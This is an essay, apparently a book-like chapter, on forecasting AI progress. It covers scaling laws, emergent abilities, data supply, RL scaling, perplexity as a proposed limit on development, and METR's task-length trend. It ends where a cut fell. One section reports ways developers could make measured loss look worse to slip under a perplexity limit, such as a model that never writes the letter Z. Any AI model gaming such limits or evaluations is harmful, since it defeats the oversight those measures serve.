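Researchers measure a model's loss on text it did not see in training, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of coming next. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the loss for the whole text is the average over all its tokens. A model that gives each correct token a 25% probability has a loss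 of 1.39, and one that gives each 50% has a loss of 0.69.

### The law of 2020

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the first widely used law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from fewer than 1,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to 1.5 billion. When each run used the best model size for its compute, loss followed a power law:

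L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant. The formula is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, like the learning curve that Rhines applied to chips. It held over more than seven orders of magnitude in compute.

The exponent of 0.05 means that ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, loss falls by about 8% a year and takes between eight and nine years to halve. Because the exponent is small, overestimating a future run's compute by a factor of three makes the loss forecast only about 5% too low.

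Later in 2020, GPT-3 was the first test of the law outside the original range. OpenAI found that loss stayed close to the curve as compute increased by another factor of 100.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their compute law would have to break down. They advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on bigger models, with only slightly more text, and they calculated that the law would at some point predict a lower loss than a model could reach with so little text. They put this point at around 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times that much compute, but by then developers were dividing compute differently between model size and text.

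### Bigger models or more text

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using fewer tokens. Two years after Kaplan's paper, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave very different advice on how to balance the two in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The table shows how to divide 100 times more compute between parameters and tokens under each paper's advice.

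| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 29 times | 10 times |
| More text | 3.5 times | 10 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited training text. E is a floor that remains at any scale, because no model can predict text perfectly. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Kaplan's compute law had no floor, so with enough compute it would have predicted a loss close to zero.

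DeepMind tested the formula by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which was four times larger. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
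| Total loss by the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU score | 60% | 67.5% |

The smaller model won, as the formula predicted. A difference of only 3% in loss came with more than seven points on the exam.

Researchers have since disagreed about why the two laws differ. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run, and Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of different lengths, which made short runs look less effective than they could be. Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced both results and found that the schedule was not essential to the difference. They traced the gap to three other choices, including how Kaplan's team counted the compute of a model's last layer. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song (2024) showed that much of the gap comes from studying small models and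 leaving out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, as Kaplan's team did. Those parameters are a large share of a small model but a tiny share of a large one.

Under either explanation, the 2020 team measured a slope accurately in small models and extended it to sizes where it no longer applied. The straight line fitted very well over seven orders of magnitude, but the team's advice on model size was still wrong.

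Chinchilla's formula also contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula. They found that the published parameters fitted the data poorly, and that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 training runs. The DeepMind team traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early.

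The correction left the main advice intact and brought the formula into line with DeepMind's two other methods, which had recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. But it raised the estimated floor of the loss from 1.69 to 1.82. For a model like Chinchilla, the loss that further scaling could remove shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16, a drop of more than a third. Estimating the floor of a loss curve from early data is about as hard as estimating the ceiling of an S-curve.

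### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

The most impressive forecast made with a scaling law is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, using at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. The prediction, made shortly after GPT-4's training began, was almost exactly right.

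OpenAI's extrapolation to GPT-4 spanned a factor of 10,000 in compute, equal to 5.7 years of fivefold annual growth. Few of the technology forecasts in earlier sections were as accurate over such a period. But OpenAI held the method constant, which nobody can do when forecasting progress by date. Its researchers knew GPT-4's design, data and compute budget, so they were forecasting the result of a plan they already had.

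OpenAI had more mixed results when forecasting GPT-4's abilities. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, it forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest one.

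The report also gave an example of a trend that reversed. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise when it was made, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right. GPT-4's exam results got most of the public attention, but OpenAI did not publish advance forecasts of them.

### Sudden abilities

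Many abilities seemed to appear without warning as models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly do three-digit addition below 13 billion parameters.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps in ability seen as language models scale came largely from how researchers scored the answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of benchmarks appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for a nearly correct answer. A ten-token answer, for example, might count only if the model gets every token right.

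| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column can rise smoothly while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, or used enough test questions to detect very small success rates, most of the jumps became gradual increases.

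This explains the shape well, but it only partly restores the ability to forecast. People who want a sum added or a program written need the whole answer to be right, so the steep curve is the one that matters to them. A forecaster can convert one column into the other only if they know how many steps the task has and whether the errors are independent. Schaeffer and other colleagues (2024) later identified a further problem with multiple-choice tests. A model's score depends on the probability it gives to the listed wrong answers as well as to the right one, and those probabilities change less regularly with scale.

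Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) also found thresholds that remained when they changed the scoring rule. Models of different sizes performed about equally well when they had the same pretraining loss. On some benchmarks, though, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell below a certain value. Loss predicted performance better than size did in their experiments, but they could find the thresholds only by training models past them.

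### How many tasks follow a curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, improved and then declined, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also completely change the shape of the scaling curve.

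The 39% probably understates what is possible for the largest models. The models in the sample had at most about 7 billion parameters, and small models often score close to chance on hard tasks, which leaves little signal to fit. Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and argued that scores on several popular benchmarks follow a simple power law if the ratio of training text to model size stays fixed. They also found that forecasting a score directly from compute worked better than forecasting the loss first and then converting it, because the errors of the two steps add up. Meta, however, had some success with the two-step method when it used small models to forecast its largest Llama 3 model's score on a set of school science questions. The forecast extrapolated across a 10,000-fold range of compute and was only slightly too low.

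Average performance across benchmark tasks is easier to forecast than performance on a single task. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI extrapolated from past results across a tenfold increase in compute and compared the predictions with known scores. The error was 6 percentage points for the average of a group of hard tasks and 18 points for a typical individual task. Averaging partly cancels out the irregularities in different tasks, much as jumps in individual technologies can add up to a fairly steady trend.

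However, an average score is useful only for a short time. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score close to the maximum. A two-year forecast of a benchmark score may therefore be correct but uninformative.

### Running out of text

In the Chinchilla formula, text matters as much as compute, and the supply of text is finite. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to run out of it between 2026 and 2032.

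At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of C operations needs about √(20C/6) tokens. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the size of Grok 4's, would need 41 trillion tokens, or about a seventh of the estimated stock. If compute grows fourfold each year, a run in 2030 would use 3 × 10²⁹ operations and need 1,000 trillion tokens, more than three times the stock.

Developers can reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as having new text, and that the benefit then fades quickly. Four passes over 300 trillion tokens would be just enough for the 2030 run. Developers also buy private data and train on text written by other models, so they can go beyond the stock of public text.

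The corrected formula predicts that with 300 trillion tokens, limited text would add only about 0.01 to the loss, compared with a floor of 1.82. This prediction extrapolates to 200 times as much text as Chinchilla used, and even small differences in loss can matter. Chinchilla's loss was only 0.05 lower than Gopher's, but it scored much higher on the exam. The formula also treats all text as equally useful, while a developer who uses the best sources first has to continue with worse ones.

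### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, press reports described disappointing gains from OpenAI's next large model, and its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Two years later, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, which largely support the reports about the pace of improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss despite being almost three years apart, although the larger GPT-4.5 was an exception.

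Anthropic's data show a similar pause. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. Several products can share one pretrained model, so a flat stretch may only mean that a company did not pretrain a new model.

The plateau was weak evidence about whether pretraining could still improve. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and quickly. Raschka argues that pretraining never stopped working and merely became "boring" because researchers were paying more attention to reinforcement learning. That seems right in hindsight, though Sutskever's description of the results of large runs up to then was also mostly right.

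### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. OpenAI used it to train o1, a model released in September 2024 that writes out long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's charts showed o1's score on a mathematics competition rising steadily with the logarithm of the compute used, both for this training and for answering each question.

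Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted a law to the training part in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, after experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. Their formula for a model's success rate R is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain and B sets the steepness. This is an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model to approach it sooner.

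"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" reports that, in its longest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run correctly forecast the next 50,000. That forecast covered a doubling of compute, while OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast covered a factor of 10,000. The curve levels off at a ceiling, but it measures the success rate on one set of problems, which cannot exceed 100%, so the ceiling does not mean that reinforcement learning as a whole is near its limit. Developers can move to harder problems, and the fitted curve then no longer applies.

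The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that the early gains from reinforcement learning would be hard to repeat. He estimated that developers had increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they started from almost nothing. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. Training compute as a whole went through a similar phase between 2012 and 2018, when developers moved from a few chips to large clusters.

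Performance also follows regular patterns as models use more computation at the time of use. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) let models try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would then have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. On a set of real software problems, one model solved 16% with a single attempt and 56% with 250. Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one is right, and users pay for them on every problem, whereas a developer pays for training once.

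These methods came into use as overall progress sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its best score has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024. Epoch AI notes that this speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, although o1 came out five months after the estimated break. Even so, the fastest progress on the index began while OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat, so someone who extrapolated abilities from pretraining alone would have missed the speedup.

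### The steep fall of 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

A forum post, gw's Shortform, gives a simpler explanation for the steep line than a lasting acceleration. On this view, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. If so, OpenAI is catching up, and the line will flatten again.

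Anthropic's figures give this some support. Its loss fell by 0.027 a year between March 2023 and June 2024, and by 0.043 a year between April and November 2026 if an unreleased model from November is included. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as much steeper in 2026. It is much steeper than the flat stretch before it, but only about 1.6 times as steep as in 2023 and early 2024. Absolute losses are not comparable between the two companies because each uses its own text, but Anthropic's curve shows nothing like a sevenfold change.

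Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of rate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. The middle row of the table uses the average rate between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, which includes both the pause and the catch-up.

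| Rate of decline per year | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (2022 to early 2026) | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| 0.057 (May 2024 to November 2026) | Mid-2027 | Autumn 2027 |
| 0.156 (since early 2026) | Early 2027 | Spring 2027 |

The middle rate is probably the safest for a forecast of more than a few months, though it rests on only two models.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports McCandlish's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10²⁶ operations, under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4 a year earlier. Compute alone would not have predicted those advances, because a scaling law describes one training method and better methods shift the whole curve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI assumes, a developer needs only 1/27 of the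 compute to reach the same loss after three years. Any forecast of loss over several years therefore depends on an extrapolation of algorithmic progress, which scaling laws do not provide.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

When OpenAI released its losses, it also released a proposal, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to set shared safety standards, including limits on development. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so it rises and falls with the loss. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's code is a perplexity of 2.14, which means that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 47%, compared with 40% for GPT-4o.

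His case assumes that a model that predicts text better must have learned more about whatever produced the text. Loss is a single number, it does not saturate as quickly as a benchmark, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It might also signal abilities that nobody is testing for. But Pachocki wrote of the window around 0.7, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". OpenAI's researchers had the same difficulty inferring abilities from loss with GPT-4.

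The measure is hard to compare between companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit. Researchers can correct for this by dividing by text length instead of the number of tokens. Ord raised the possibility that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from testing on code, since developers now train more heavily on code.

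Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper and by then Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to using it as the basis for a limit. His main evidence came from OpenAI's own models. The table shows these models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, as 机器之心 reports them.

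| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not how much more it can do.

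His second objection was that developers could make loss look worse with almost no downside. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, and a company could raise it by changing how a training run ends, or by adding a second training goal, without harming the finished product. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. They expect auditors to catch anything so obvious but worry about subtler versions. This problem arises mainly once a limit exists. The losses published so far are less likely to be distorted this way, since developers have good reason to want low losses for their own research.

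Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which he thought could be less safe. Pachocki had partly anticipated the criticism. In his post, he listed advances outside pretraining among the measure's weaknesses and proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements".

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much AI progress does not show up as lower loss. He measured the perplexity of the pretrained model behind each of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a line that predicts the Epoch index from loss and release date. At a fixed loss, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%)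 therefore came without any improvement in loss. The result was about the same whether he measured perplexity on code or on web text, which weakens Ord's objection a little. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, which may depend more on reinforcement learning.

The trends in loss and capability scores also differ for 2026. 机器之心 reports that METR found no acceleration in the Epoch index to match the sevenfold one in OpenAI's loss. This may be partly because loss measures the prediction of a single token, while benchmarks let a model write at length before it answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a 5 December note in which METR suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output. If the newest models gain less from long reasoning than their predecessors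 did, for example, a sharp improvement in prediction could produce only an ordinary rise in scores. METR calls this a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research reports.

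## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon expresses an AI model's ability in hours of skilled human work. For someone who wants to know what work a model can do, this is much easier to understand than a loss of 0.76, and METR's chart now shows the best-known exponential trend in AI. By late 2026, horizons had grown much faster than METR's original trend line, although figures from real work inside AI companies were far lower.

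### From timed attempts to a trend line

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on each task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that these professionals have about five years of experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task with two successful attempts, of one hour and four hours, counts as a two-hour task. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, METR lacks reliable timings for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate for those.

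Each AI model attempts the same tasks, usually six times each, with software tools and limits on time and output. A program scores the results, and people check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon completes half-hour tasks 80% of the time and eight-hour tasks 20% of the time. Regressing the logarithm of h on the models' release dates gives the trend line.

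A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and models usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

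### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, based on models released between 2019 and early 2025, with hints of faster growth from 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) gives the doubling time from that update as 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

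| Period or update | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes time horizons in the earlier chart as doubling every four months. That matches the more recent trend rather than the original seven-month doubling time, so the November figure mostly confirms an acceleration already visible in earlier data.

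The original trend line was too low. It predicted that AI would complete 40-hour tasks, a working week, in the spring of 2028, but Faisal reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about that length by November 2026, roughly a year and a half earlier. Kwa and colleagues' steeper fit, which used only the few models in their data from 2024 and 2025, did much better. It predicted tasks of a working month in late 2026 or 2027, and at the current pace horizons would reach that length in mid-2027. Longer histories gave better forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs, but here the longer history would have given a worse one. The comparison is somewhat imprecise because METR changed its tasks in between, and the human times for the new long tasks are partly estimates.

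The update also tested work whose results are hard to check quickly. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fell short, according to Newsroom America. A doubling time measured on easily checked tasks is therefore weak evidence about when AI could direct research on its own.

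### An S-curve fitted to the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a single logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point, after which each month adds less than the month before, fell on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

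A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after the curve's inflection point, so if the curve passes close to GPT-5's 137 minutes, its ceiling must be below about twice that, or four and a half hours.

This result depends heavily on how the fit measures errors. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. The table compares how the two methods treat two hypothetical errors.

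| Miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% too high for a model with a two-hour horizon | 144 | 0.009 |
| 100 times too high for GPT-2 (2 seconds) | 11 | 21 |

When errors are measured in minutes, the small miss on the recent model counts 13 times as much as the enormous miss on GPT-2. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and the growth of the first five years barely affects it. Those models lie close to a straight line on a linear scale, and the middle of a logistic curve is nearly straight too.

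Someone who cares about errors in minutes could reasonably fit the data this way. But the uncertainty in METR's estimates is proportional to their size, so the newest horizons are the least certain in minutes, and this method gives them the most weight. Sandberg and colleagues found that S-curves fitted to early data tend to put the slowdown close to the present, and this fit shows the same bias. METR rejects logistic fits because small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings when only the early part of the curve is visible.

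### A product of two curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which gives a reason for a slowdown. It multiplies two abilities:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here d is the release date and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The base ability b comes from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. The reasoning ability r comes from training models to think step by step, and its term is zero for models without that training. In the main version of the model, both abilities follow logistic curves.

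The fitted curves have inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models began to level off shortly after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, and rapid gains in reasoning then kept the overall trend going.

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which k identical logistic curves take off at regular intervals and multiply together. At first all k factors grow exponentially, so the product's growth rate is k times that of any one factor. The growth rate falls by one step each time a factor levels off, and progress stops when the last factor does. Progress therefore follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart only if new breakthroughs keep arriving regularly. For Intel's chips they did so for half a century, in the successive waves that Burg and Ausubel identified. Ge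 and colleagues left it to others to judge whether AI will have another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

Their evidence for the shape of these curves is weak. They compared the models by mean squared error in the horizon itself.

| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 |
| Product of logistic curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Product of exponential curves | 2,875 |

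The poor score in the last row is odd, because a product of exponentials could match METR's line almost exactly by shrinking the reasoning term towards zero. It arose because Ge and colleagues fitted the product models to successes and failures on individual tasks, then scored them on a different quantity. The ranking therefore reflects the fitting methods as well as the shapes of the curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that they tested every model on the data used to fit it.

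They said they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, without offering a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible.

New measurements soon contradicted the single curve. The paper is dated 9 February 2026, and on 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the lower end of the 95% interval, 5.3 hours, was above the curve's ceiling. METR had enlarged its task suite by then, which changed the scale somewhat, but that can't explain the horizon of a working week that models reached by November.

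The product model held up a little longer. Its forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026, when the trend was at roughly four or five hours. Reasoning was then about halfway to its ceiling, so the overall horizon could roughly double, to about eight to ten hours, or a fifth to a quarter of a working week. The more general claim that growth will end if breakthroughs stop is still unresolved, because the gains of 2026 could have come from a new breakthrough or from more of the same training in reasoning.

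### A forecast that trusted the trend

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, also made a forecast in early 2026 but assumed that exponential growth would continue. Cotra explains the calculation in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Slightly less than two doublings a year would take that to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the trend might have steepened, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

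The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came about five weeks later. Cotra didn't take the number literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. In March Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative and no longer thought it plausible that models would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

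By November the best horizons were around 40 hours, at the upper edge of Cotra's range. Almost all of Cotra's error came from the assumed growth rate. Starting from five hours, a horizon that doubles every seven months reaches 16 hours after a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 50. Even so, Cotra's median was too low by less than a factor of two, while the single logistic curve's ceiling was too low by a factor of about nine.

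### How much the hours mean

The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the latest rate and more than two years at the original rate. When METR added a preview version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

*How to game the METR plot* (2025), a forum post by shash42, had made a similar complaint when horizons were shorter. Only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning tasks, and OpenAI had said openly that it trained its coding models for such work. The post argues that the chart will generalise poorly because it measures exactly what developers are working on, though it does not accuse them of trying to improve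 their position on it. That overlap is a more lasting problem for forecasters than the small sample, because adding tasks of the same kind would not fix it.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changes the doubling time. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. Their times would then understate how long those tasks take a typical professional, and horizons would be growing even faster than the chart shows. Testing for this bias would require data that METR has not released.

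Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of time are unequal steps in difficulty, but this affects the newest models less. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes mainly distorts the horizons of models from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, their method and METR's give nearly the same results. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. The straight-line trend in those logarithms is therefore a good record of ability on these tasks, even where the horizons in hours are doubtful.

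Longer tasks could still break this pattern. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than a day. If difficulty leveled off again, horizons would jump with little gain in ability, and if it rose steeply, they would stall even as models kept improving. Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty outside software. METR found little correlation between human time and AI success in tests of video understanding, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

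### Work inside OpenAI and Google

Naam's comparison of benchmark results with real research work raises a larger doubt. At 80% success, matched models had benchmark-based horizons 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' internal figures. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's hours. For 1 September 2026, the best model's converted horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

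If the gap stayed constant, the extrapolation could still hold with a delay of about a year and a half, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, and the benchmark trend will be a poor guide to work inside AI companies. Four months of data from one company, though, can't establish a growth rate. In an earlier study of other domains, METR found exponential trends similar to the one in software, though at different levels.

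Naam lists three objections to the comparison. The Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data, and some of the real tasks may be impossible.

Impossible tasks would strongly affect results at 80% reliability. If no model can do 15% of the tasks, for example because they require access that models lack, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% of the tasks are impossible, no model can reach 80%. At 50% reliability, with the same 15% impossible, a model would need to complete only 59% of the rest. A few impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap, and figures at 50% would be a better test.

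METR's results still support Naam's general point. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. A 40-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do a week of an employee's normal work, however quickly horizons double.

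### If compute grows more slowly

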